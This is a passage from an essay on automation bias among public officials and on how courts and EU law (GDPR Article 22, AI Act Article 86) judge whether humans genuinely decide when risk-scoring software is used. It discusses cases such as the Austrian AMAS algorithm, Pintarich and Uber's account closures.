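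Suppose a judge wants only to minimise blame, and expects 10 units of it for releasing someone who then commits a crime and 1 unit for detaining someone unnecessarily. If *p* is the probability that the person would commit a crime if released, release carries less expected blame when 10*p* < 1 − *p*, or when *p* is below about 9 per cent. If a lenient recommendation cuts the blame for a bad release to 4 units, the judge will release people up to a risk of 20 per cent. If a recommendation to detain doubles the blame for a bad release to 20 units, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. The judge's estimate of the risk is the same in all three cases.

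There is evidence of something like this in Kentucky, where a bail reform used risk scores to set a lenient default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk prediction by comparing cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases.

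Albright argues that the recommendations protected judges' reputations. The result is consistent with this, but the study doesn't measure blame directly. Judges may also have read the default as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to accept than to replace. The study is stronger evidence that a recommendation can change decisions independently of the prediction behind it than it is of why judges followed the recommendations.

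According to Lee and colleagues, Albright found that judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened racial disparities in detention. This resembles selective adherence, here among experienced officials deciding real cases. Judges may have seen relevant facts that the records do not contain, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply followed the score.

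Wagner worried that officials take the blame for a machine's errors. In Kentucky, the recommendation may instead have protected officials from blame. Similar protection could explain why Croydon officers cited the green rating when they granted visas. If the visitor overstays, the officer can point to the low-risk rating to justify the decision, whereas an officer who grants a visa against a high-risk rating has to defend the decision without that support.

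### What managers want and what officials can still do

Officials may follow a recommendation because they take it as a sign of what their employer wants. This could explain why releases fell after ICE changed its detention software. The same motive appeared in interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Participants saw it as their role to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness. Only 13 volunteers were interviewed, and they worked for private companies, so their answers illustrate the motive but don't show how common it is among officials.

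If a manager expects officers to accept high-risk ratings, an officer who defers to them has understood the job correctly and is not really making a mistake about the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes a similar distinction between an individual operator's automation bias and the decisions of senior military commanders, who may create risks by choosing how their forces use AI.

Officials can resist such expectations quietly. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in an American police department and a criminal court, where staff often resisted algorithmic tools. Where staff did adopt the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of their work. Polish counsellors similarly adjusted their answers to get the profile they wanted. A high rate of recorded agreement may therefore reflect fear of open disagreement as much as trust.

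An official who stops forming an independent view of each file may gradually lose the ability to do so, and then will need the software. This worry is reasonable, but the studies discussed here did not follow officials for years and test how well they decided without help. Virginia's judges became less reliant on their tool over time, but they had learned to sentence before it arrived, so new staff may be in a different position. Asylum caseworkers at the Home Office have little time to build up judgment, with or without AI, because turnover is high. An authority could measure any loss of skill by asking staff to decide a few closed files each year without seeing the software's output.

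### How strong the evidence is for each cause

| Possible cause | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Special trust in computers | Long-automated fields such as aviation; little sign of it among Dutch civil servants | Short experiments may miss habits that take months to form |
| Agreement with existing beliefs | Dutch experiments and Kentucky bail decisions | Did not appear among Dutch civil servants |
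| Lack of independent information | Contrast between hotline workers and online participants | The two groups differed in many other ways |
| Managers' expectations | Detention decisions after ICE changed its software | Officers may have trusted the new recommendations |
| Protection from blame | Borderline bail decisions in Kentucky | Nobody measured blame directly |
| Caseload and the cost of departing | Known targets and approval rules; a formal model | No comparison before and after a change in targets |
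| Loss of skill | Reasoning from how people learn | No long-term test of officials working unaided |

The best-supported claim is that a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information about the person. The American detention and bail studies both show this in real cases, although they do not establish exactly why it happens. The evidence that officials interpret advice in light of their own beliefs is fairly good but inconsistent. Automation bias in its general form has the weakest support among the causes researchers have tested directly on public officials. Caseloads and loss of skill may matter just as much in practice, but their influence is mainly inferred from working conditions.

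## How have courts judged whether officials really decide?

Researchers can estimate how far officials follow software across thousands of files, but a court has to rule on one decision or one system, usually with much less evidence. Judges have asked whether an official made a decision at all, and whether software determined the result in practice. The visa officer who read the file for four minutes and then refused the application clearly made a decision, but it is harder to establish whether the high-risk mark determined it.

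The most detailed litigation on decisive automation comes from Austria, where the data protection authority and the public employment service fought for five years over a tool that was never used nationwide.

### How the Austrian algorithm grouped jobseekers

In 2016 Austria's employment service, the AMS, began to develop AMAS, a "labour market opportunities assistance system". It planned to make the tool compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. According to the judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) in the case, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), AMAS calculated how likely a person was to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten facts: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market and how long the person's case had been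 open.

The score placed each jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low chances of finding work. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) explains that the AMS wanted to concentrate on the middle group. People with good chances would probably find work without help, and people with very poor chances might not find it even with help. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site that reported on the 2025 ruling, describes what each group was to receive.

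| Predicted chances | Planned support |
|---|---|
| High | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to every service |
| Low | 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

Suppose a 54-year-old shop assistant with a bad back wants to retrain as a bookkeeper. Her age and health lower her score, and the software places her in the low group. She can still get most kinds of help, but not the bookkeeping course if it counts as expensive specialised training.

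AMAS did not consider motivation, debts, addiction or housing, and it recorded education in only three levels. The adviser was supposed to fill these gaps in conversation and made the final decision on the group. If the shop assistant disagreed with the adviser's view of her chances, the adviser had to record this in her support agreement. The group did not determine her unemployment benefit, which the AMS decides in a separate procedure.

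### The ban and its first reversal

The data protection authority investigated AMAS on its own initiative. On 16 August 2020 it prohibited the AMS from using the tool from the start of 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It argued that scoring people produced new information about them, an "informational added value", which legislation had to mention expressly. It also considered the tool in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but in the authority's view these guidelines did not bind the AMS and could not be reviewed externally. An adviser might also base an individual decision on the score alone.

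The AMS challenged the ban in the Federal Administrative Court and won on 18 December 2020. The court found that the law on the employment service gave the AMS enough authority to use the tool. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions taken without any human intervention, and noted that the guidelines required advisers to discuss the score with the jobseeker and then decide for themselves.

The authority had warned that shorter appointments could lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court called this a separate matter, because the case concerned whether the planned processing was lawful, not whether the AMS would prevent its misuse. It therefore treated routine acceptance as a possible breach of the rules by staff and did not consider whether the system's design made it likely. Under this approach, evidence about the advisers' habits could not have changed the result.

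### What the Supreme Administrative Court asked for in 2023

The authority appealed. The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It rejected the authority's main objection, which concerned the legal basis. The AMS uses no coercive powers when it advises jobseekers, so the strict Austrian rule on data processing by public authorities did not apply. The law also described the service's task clearly enough to permit ordinary processing of data, including information about health problems that limit the work a person can do.

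The remaining question was whether Article 22 applied. SCHUFA involved a credit agency and a separate lender, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same reasoning to a score and an adviser within one organisation. Under that reasoning, calculating the AMAS score would be an automated decision if the score decisively determined a person's group and so affected them significantly. This could be so even though advisers made the final decision, because the lender in SCHUFA did too.

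The court also explained that guidelines and training could not settle the question, because they might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive. For example, the adviser might talk to the shop assistant for half an hour about her back, her savings and her wish to retrain, and conclude that she belongs in the medium group. The adviser might still leave her in the low group because a personal impression seems a weak reason to contradict a statistical model. The score would then have determined the result even though the adviser considered other facts.

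The Supreme Administrative Court's conclusion was conditional, so Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco go too far when they present the ruling as a finding that AMAS's output was an automated decision. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers were to consider, how much weight those factors would have, or how advisers were supposed to use the score. Without these facts, the Supreme Administrative Court could not tell whether the score was decisive, so it sent the case back for an oral hearing.

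If the score was decisive, the AMS needed an exception to Article 22, but the law on the employment service contained no suitable authorisation. Mike (2026) notes in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that SCHUFA confirmed the article as a prohibition in principle, ending an earlier debate among lawyers. The authority could therefore enforce it against AMAS even though no jobseeker had complained.

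### The ruling of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again, this time because it found, based on several features of the system, that the advisers really decided. PPC Land quotes the court's conclusion that their involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

| Evidence | How it was meant to protect the adviser's judgment |
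|---|---|
| Training | Advisers learned to assess chances themselves and to look for facts that the model lacked |
| Interviews | A personal conversation with the jobseeker came before every assessment |
| Power to correct | Advisers could depart from the score, and sometimes had to; the software could not overwrite their corrections |
| Explanations | Advisers could see why the software had chosen a group, and could ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful result |
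| Monitoring | Offices tracked advisers' changes and could intervene if someone accepted scores routinely |
| Complaints | Each office had an ombudsperson, and advisers recorded jobseekers' objections |

Several of these features were documented before the ruling. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (August 2025), a presentation from a German network for digital government, lists the interviews, training, ombuds office and monitoring. It also includes the idea that advisers should treat AMAS as a second opinion.

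The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own discretion, and argued that the score could bias advisers without their realizing it. The court answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive, given the clear guidelines and the controls.

The AMS won its case too late to benefit. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the service would not revive the tool, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the older statistical method. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but the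 AMS had already deleted it.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still try an extraordinary one, as Eurofound notes. There is no public sign that it did. In its report on 2025, the authority (the Datenschutzbehörde) discusses a selection of the Federal Administrative Court's rulings, but does not mention this one or any appeal against it.

### Can rules on paper show what advisers would do?

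The court had to judge AMAS before its nationwide launch. A pilot had begun in late 2018, but nobody could observe how advisers across the country would behave once they had to use the tool. The authority's ban therefore rested on a prediction, and it was reasonable to ask for more support than a general human tendency to follow recommendations. If that tendency were enough to justify a ban, no amount of training or supervision could make a decision-support tool lawful.

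The research on deference also gives the court some support. American child welfare workers often resisted wrong scores when they had other information about the case, and Austrian advisers would have had such information because they were to interview every jobseeker. The interview is therefore better evidence of independence than an instruction to think critically, because it gives the adviser information for assessing the score.

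But Polish job centres had a similar arrangement on paper, and their counsellors mostly held very short interviews and almost never changed the proposed group. Officials' power to correct a proposal is therefore weak evidence of how often they will use it. For the same reason, the Austrian authority's point about shorter appointments deserved a factual answer.

Of the items on the court's list, monitoring comes closest to addressing how advisers behave. Before the launch, however, it was mainly a plan to check whether advisers routinely accepted the scores. PPC Land's account includes neither pilot figures on how often advisers made corrections nor a rate that would have required an office to act.

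The AMS could probably have produced useful figures. Its staff instructions, *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, distinguish between the chances "calculated by the computer" and those "set by the adviser". If the service stored both, an auditor could have compared them.

Even that comparison would need careful interpretation. Suppose the software puts 1,000 people in the low group. Advisers who hadn't seen the score would have put 700 of them there and 300 in the medium group, but advisers who see it move only 50 up. The AMS could cite the 50 corrections as proof that advisers think for themselves, and the authority could cite the 950 acceptances as proof that they don't. The relevant figure is the 250 people who stay in the low group because of the score. Finding it requires some advisers to assess people before they see the software's result.

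The court's phrase "no indications" also affects who has to produce such evidence. The CJEU recalled in SCHUFA, in a passage the Supreme Administrative Court quoted, that an organisation must be able to prove it follows the basic principles of data protection. This suggests the AMS should have had to show that the score was not decisive. From the available accounts, the 2025 court seems to have accepted the design as sufficient proof and then looked to the authority for signs that the design would fail.

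The authority is partly responsible for the lack of evidence, because its ban prevented the use of the tool that would have produced it. A narrower order might have let a few offices use AMAS while independent researchers compared advisers' assessments with and without the score. That would have exposed some jobseekers to a possibly unlawful system, but for a limited time and in a group small enough for the AMS to review each case afterwards.

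The Supreme Administrative Court has since insisted on concrete facts in a different setting, a credit-score case (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A man had asked a credit agency for information about his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court held that this possibility was not enough and set aside the lower court's ruling on 11 June 2026, because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about this man or that the score had influenced it.

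This approach suits disputes about past decisions, where records may show what happened. A regulator reviewing a system before its launch has no past decisions to examine. If courts required the same kind of proof at that stage, they would approve almost any system that nominally included a human, and no one could show that the system decided people's cases until it had already affected them.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody had read

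The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned whether an official had made a decision at all. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which according to the letter included the interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest and said the letter was a mistake. An officer had entered details into a computer system, which filled in a template, and had not read the letter before it was sent.

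Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the remaining interest. In their view, an official makes a decision by reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but the officer had not reached one about the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automated systems. He said it would undermine administrative law if an authority could disown what it had presented as a decision by citing what its officer had been thinking. His concern is practical, because the person who receives a letter cannot know whether anyone thought about it. Mr Pintarich had acted on an official document that looked final.

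The majority's test protects public revenue from clerical errors and keeps the power to waive interest with the officials to whom Parliament gave it, rather than with templates. But it is a poor test for de facto automation, because an officer who thinks "the software recommends refusal, so I refuse" has gone through a mental process and reached a conclusion. The visa officer would easily pass the test, even if no improvement in the applicant's papers could have changed the result.

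### Haghshenas and the Chinook software

The Canadian Federal Court took a different approach in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). A visa officer had refused an Iranian applicant a work permit, partly because the officer was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant objected to the use of Chinook, an Excel-based tool that Canada's immigration department built to speed up its work. Chinook takes data from the department's main case system and displays it in a spreadsheet, so officers can go through many applications without opening each part of every file. It also helps them write notes and standard reasons.

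Justice Brown accepted that software had assembled some of the input. He called the software artificial intelligence, although the department maintains that Chinook contains none. He found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision. The court then had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable given the file and the officer's reasons. If it was, using software did not make it unlawful. He upheld the refusal.

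Courts have good reasons for this approach. A judge can read a file and a set of reasons, but can't reconstruct what an officer would have thought after seeing a different screen. The applicant had raised general doubts about Chinook without showing how it had affected his own application. Judges applying the reasonableness test can also catch some effects of automation, such as when standard wording doesn't address a document that answers the officer's concern.

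Reasonableness review cannot catch a refusal that software caused if the file can also justify it. Suppose the spreadsheet shows the visa applicant's large deposit but omits the page where the employer explains it. The officer refuses because of the deposit and gives a sensible reason. If a reasonable officer could have rejected the explanation, the refusal may survive, even though this officer never considered it and might have found it convincing. *Haghshenas* therefore settles who legally made the decision, but not how much the arrangement of the file influenced it.

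### Uber's human reviewers

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts after its systems detected possible fraud. Uber argued that people had made the decisions, because specialist staff investigated the signals and two of them had to agree. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

The appeal court found that the human involvement Uber described was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nothing suggested that they had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Having two people sign off did not make the review meaningful if both only confirmed what the software had detected.

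Uber is a company, but the same article governs companies and public authorities, so the ruling can be compared closely with the Austrian one. The Dutch judges counted the lack of a conversation against Uber, while the Austrian court treated compulsory interviews as evidence for the AMS. Both courts asked what reviewers knew and whether they could use it. The outcomes therefore differed partly because of the facts, since an Austrian adviser had a much better chance to learn something the software had missed.

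The courts also differed in what they expected of the organisation. The Amsterdam court reviewed decisions that had already harmed people and held Uber's vague account of the review against the company, whereas the Federal Administrative Court assessed a planned system and accepted a detailed account of how review should work. A public authority with thorough guidelines will do better under either approach, but only the Dutch approach puts much pressure on the authority to show that somebody followed them.

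### Separating the two questions

| Case | Did a person decide? | Was the decision free of decisive automation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* (2018) | No, because the officer had reached no conclusion on the interest | The question did not arise | The letter did not waive the interest |
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | Yes, the visa officer | The court reviewed the reasons instead | The refusal stood |
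| Uber appeal (2023) | Staff took part, according to Uber | No, their review was little more than symbolic | Article 22 applied |
| AMAS (2023) | Advisers were to have the last word | Unknown without more facts | The case went back to the lower court |
| AMAS (2025) | Yes, the advisers | Yes, according to the planned safeguards | The court annulled the ban |

A finding that no human decided can help or harm the person affected, depending on the law. Mr Pintarich lost the benefit of a favourable letter because of such a finding, whereas Uber's drivers gained the protection of Article 22 because human review was found to be symbolic. An authority using similar software in different cases may therefore argue that an official decided when it defends a refusal, but that nobody did when it wants to disown a mistaken approval.

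Legislation can prevent some of these disputes. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. The government therefore cannot disown such a decision just by showing that no official thought about it, although the Act provides ways to correct some errors.

In 2026 the Austrian government proposed amending the general administrative procedure law to allow automated official rulings. The Austrian Economic Chamber defended the plan as a way to handle large numbers of simple, standardised procedures. The digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) replied that AI could make administration more efficient, but that a human must keep final responsibility for the state's decisions and that full automation would threaten legal certainty for businesses. Such a law could provide the authorisation that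 Article 22 requires. Courts would then have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, without first establishing whether an official had really decided. The law might not have covered AMAS, however, because the Supreme Administrative Court had classed the advisers' work as a service rather than as issuing official rulings.

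## What can an affected person find out and challenge?

The woman in the visa case suspects that software decided her application, but she can't tell from her refusal letter. She can use the special rights that come with automated decisions only if her refusal was one, and the visa office holds almost all the evidence: the high-risk mark, the four minutes the officer spent on her file and the outcomes of other files with that mark. Older rules on reasons, discretion, discrimination and accurate records apply whether a person or a program decided, but they were not designed to uncover the influence of software.

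### The authority's first answer

If the visa office is in an EU country, she can start by using Article 15 of the GDPR to ask for the personal data the office holds about her. For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The office can reply that an officer made the decision, so there is no automated logic to explain. She can't test that reply without knowing what the officer saw and did.

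She can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the visa office. Such complaints are usually quicker and cheaper than going to court and do not require a lawyer, according to *Contesting automation*, an overview of legal challenges to technology in migration (Palmiotto and Ozkul, 2024). But Palmiotto and Ozkul found that affected people seldom challenge these tools themselves, possibly because they lack knowledge and resources. Campaign groups bring most of the challenges, often after long searches for information.

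Those searches can take longer than the law allows for a challenge. In England, a person must normally seek judicial review promptly and within three months of the decision. A public body has one month to answer a request for personal data, and can extend this to three months if the request is complex. A person may therefore have to file a claim before she knows whether she has grounds for one.

Suing can reveal facts, because English public bodies must be candid with the court when they defend a judicial review. Migrants who had crossed the Channel in small boats challenged the Home Office for seizing their phones and extracting the data. The department at first denied having a blanket policy of doing this, but later had to admit it. The High Court ruled the policy unlawful in 2022.

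### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled how much a person can learn when a decision counts as automated. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The agency added nothing, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough.

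The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by sending her a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

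In the visa case, such an explanation might be that one more punctual return would have changed the mark to low-risk. The applicant would then know what to document in a new application. She would know how the software responds to different papers, but not whether the officer would have decided differently given a different mark, which the visa office may never have studied.

The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much to disclose. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out, consumers still have no direct right to the disputed information. But a regulator that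 sees it can check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not do when her score contradicted the refusal.

The judgment should help even someone whose decision was not automated, because the CJEU treated the credit profile that the agency had generated as personal data, which CK could obtain through the ordinary right of access. By the same reasoning, the high-risk mark is data about the visa applicant, whatever the officer did with it. The officer's own assessment may be harder to get. In *YS and Others* (2014), which concerned Dutch residence permits, the CJEU held that facts about an applicant in an official's internal note were personal data but the official's legal analysis was not.

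### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the dispute over whether a person or the system decided. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social ministry, concludes that the article applies even when a person alone makes the decision, if it is based on the system's output.

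They take the system's "role" to mean what people and machines each contribute. A proper answer to the visa applicant would mention the mark and, if this is the office's practice, explain that officers examine recent deposits only in high-risk files. She needs this information most, and the GDPR does not clearly entitle her to it.

She would still have to show that the refusal was based on the output. The Act's preamble uses the stricter phrase "based mainly", and some commentators think the article excludes decisions that software only partly prepared. Hospes and colleagues think the output need only have been relevant and more than subordinate, because a preamble cannot override the article. Their reading fits the text better, but the visa office could still argue that the mark was a minor factor. The right also does not cover systems that are exempt from the high-risk label because they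 only perform preparatory tasks, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.

AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the GDPR right may limit the practical effect of Article 86, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same explanation. This arrangement is useful in cases of de facto automation, however, because an office that denies that a decision was automated to avoid the GDPR duty may owe an explanation under Article 86 instead.

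The starting date of the Article 86 right is unclear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and this year's amendment did not explicitly postpone Article 86. But the right depends on the high-risk classification rules, which the amendment postponed, so it probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027.

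Public authorities may have even longer to comply. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A visa office that installs its software in 2026 and doesn't significantly change it could argue that it owes no explanation until August 2030. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used in their case also starts in December 2027 at the earliest, so until then an applicant may not know to ask for an explanation.

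No court has yet clarified these points. Smith (2026) reported in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that two cases before the CJEU relied on Article 86, but thought neither could succeed on that basis yet. One of them, EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), concerns automatically generated phone bills, which are not on the Act's high-risk list.

### Reasons that hide the software

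The duty to give reasons already applies to many public decisions. Under the EU's Visa Code, an office that refuses a short-stay visa must state its grounds on a standard form, and the applicant can appeal. She has to show that the reasons are missing, too vague to answer or unsupported by the file, which she can do without proving anything about software.

In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), the Netherlands had refused two visas because other member states objected. The CJEU held that the refusals must identify the objecting state and its specific ground, with the essence of its reasons where appropriate. An applicant could argue by analogy that an office should also disclose a software-generated risk mark on which it relied. The argument has some force, since in both cases the person can't answer an objection whose source is hidden. But a risk mark, unlike the objecting states, has no formal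 power to block a visa.

Her greater difficulty is that a letter clearly explaining the officer's doubts about the deposit would satisfy the duty to give reasons, however much the mark had influenced the decision. If the reasons are inadequate, a court will usually order a new decision, and the office can refuse her again with a better explanation.

### When an output becomes a fixed rule

In English law and the systems derived from it, an official with discretion must not "fetter" it by applying a policy so rigidly that the individual case no longer matters. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the ministry refused its application for investment grants because it gave none for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a ministry that handles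 many similar applications may adopt a rule, provided that it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

An officer who refuses every applicant marked high-risk treats the mark as such a rule. The legal test is therefore close to whether any realistic improvement in the applicant's papers would have changed the result. The test also allows an officer to give the mark considerable weight, which is sensible if the tool is accurate.

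One refusal can rarely prove that an officer was unwilling to listen. The applicant needs either an instruction telling officers to follow the risk rating or figures on many cases. If officers refused 995 of 1,000 high-risk applicants, including people with excellent papers, the figures would support her. In Croydon, officers granted so many red applications that the figures would not help her. The lawyers in the New York detention case had supporting figures from ICE and won a preliminary injunction.

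This argument also requires that the official had discretion. If a statute requires officers to refuse anyone without a valid passport, an officer who refuses such a person has not fettered any discretion, although a false reading by the passport software would still be an error of fact.

### Discrimination and wrong data

Discrimination law concerns how a practice affects different groups, so it applies whether the software or the officer made the final choice. The applicant can point to a neutral-looking criterion that puts people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. In both EU and British law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the authority. Those facts are hard to get because she knows only her own result.

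Discrimination law also has exceptions that affect immigration cases. The EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and a British minister can authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities. A tool that openly uses nationality in its scoring may therefore be easier to defend than one that disadvantages an ethnic group through some other criterion.

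British public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they use a tool. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, which the court accepted might be commercially understandable but held did not release the police from their duty. Mr Bridges won this point without proving that the software was biased, so the duty is useful to people who can't inspect a tool.

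The right to correct personal data works best against a definite factual mistake. If the visa office's records wrongly show that the applicant overstayed on her earlier trip, she can send the passport stamps and demand a correction. The CJEU applied this right to an asylum register in *Deldits* (2025), where Hungary had recorded a transgender refugee's gender as female. Hungary could ask the refugee for reasonable evidence of the mistake, but not for proof of surgery.

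A prediction is much harder to correct, because the office can say that "high risk" accurately records what the software calculated, whether or not she would have gone home on time. Correcting an input is therefore more promising than disputing the mark, and she can then ask the office to run the calculation again. She still has to use the correction in an appeal or a new application, because it doesn't cancel the refusal.

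### The passenger data ruling

The CJEU set out its most detailed requirements for human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the rules under which EU countries collect passenger name records from airlines. Software compares the records with police databases and preset criteria for identifying possible terrorists and serious criminals. A specialist unit must review each match individually "by non-automated means" before passing it to the authorities that may act on it.

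The court found that this review needs clear rules and objective criteria. The reviewers must be able to check whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the automated processing discriminated. They must keep records that let others verify that the processing was lawful. Where appropriate, the authorities that receive the result must prefer the reviewers' conclusion to the software's.

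The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It reasoned that a reviewer and the affected person might be unable to find out why such a system produced a match. The ruling does not ban all software developed with machine learning, but an authority that can't explain a match will struggle to show that anyone reviewed it properly.

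In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five in six people identified by the automated processing were false matches. This is evidence against Wagner's suspicion that officers will almost never disregard a hit, at least where a specialist unit reviews hits away from the border queue. It also shows how many people such software could harm if review were only a formality.

A person who receives an adverse decision must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authority does not have to reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The person must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. This rule would help the visa applicant greatly, but the judgment interprets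 legislation on passenger data, so she would have to persuade a court to extend it to her case.

### Registers and immigration exemptions

A public register of algorithms could at least tell her which software the visa office uses. The Dutch government runs a national one, and some cities have their own. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examined a city register that listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The register's entry on Avola, a benefits tool, lists the data, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. Yet in workshops and interviews with eight people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society, the researchers identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including a person's inability to contest a wrongful decision.

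The same paper reports a common complaint that registers contain either too little information to be useful or too much technical detail for citizens. Rotterdam's auditors could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform. Registers may still do some good inside an authority, because staff have to list their systems and consider the risks. They are more useful to an ombudsman or a campaign group than to someone who has received a refusal, because an entry describes the tool but not what it did in that person's case.

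Information about migration tools is often not public. The AI Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but authorities will register those for migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement in a section closed to the public. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, but allows exemptions for sensitive information.

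Britain also lets the Home Office restrict a person's access to their own data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, challenged this exemption, and the courts found it unlawful in 2021 and again, after an amendment, in 2023. Since March 2024 the department has had to weigh each case, record its decision and normally tell the person that it has used the exemption. The exemption does not cover the right to correct data, but people can't use that right on records they haven't seen. A separate exemption in freedom of information law protected the redacted parts of the IPIC guides.

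### Would disclosure help people evade checks?

Authorities argue that applicants who know the criteria will adapt to them. If a visa office revealed that two years in the same job lowers the risk score, some people would forge employment letters. An agent who collected a few hundred individual explanations could also work out roughly where the threshold lies, even if no single explanation revealed it.

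The risk that applicants will game published criteria depends on what a good score brings. A dishonest applicant had much to gain from knowing how to get a green rating from the British streaming tool, because a green rating meant a lighter check. Knowing that an employment letter counts towards the score is of little use to a forger if officers verify the letter whatever the score. Some criteria, such as age and nationality, are almost impossible to manipulate, and publishing them would mainly expose the authority to criticism. Others reward behaviour that the authority wants, such as returning home on time, even when an applicant does so to improve her record.

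In 2020, the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible welfare and tax fraud. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because people might adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The court found that the legislation breached the right to private life because it was not transparent enough for anyone to verify how the system worked. The state had a legitimate reason to fight fraud, but the judges could not check the safeguards it relied on.

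An agency can also disclose information to a court or regulator without publishing it. Dun & Bradstreet had to give disputed information to a regulator or court, and the passenger data ruling distinguishes a general explanation from a court's examination of the criteria. The risk of evasion may justify withholding exact weights from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold them from a judge. It is an even weaker reason for refusing to tell the applicant that her file was marked high-risk, because learning what the officer saw doesn't let her change a decision the office has already made.

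## Which safeguards make human review effective?

The visa applicant's rights to reasons, data and appeal help her only after the office has refused her. Effective review would catch a mistake before the refusal goes out. European and British rules set out what reviewers need to catch mistakes, but contain much less on how an authority can show that its reviewers do so.

### What the rules ask of reviewers

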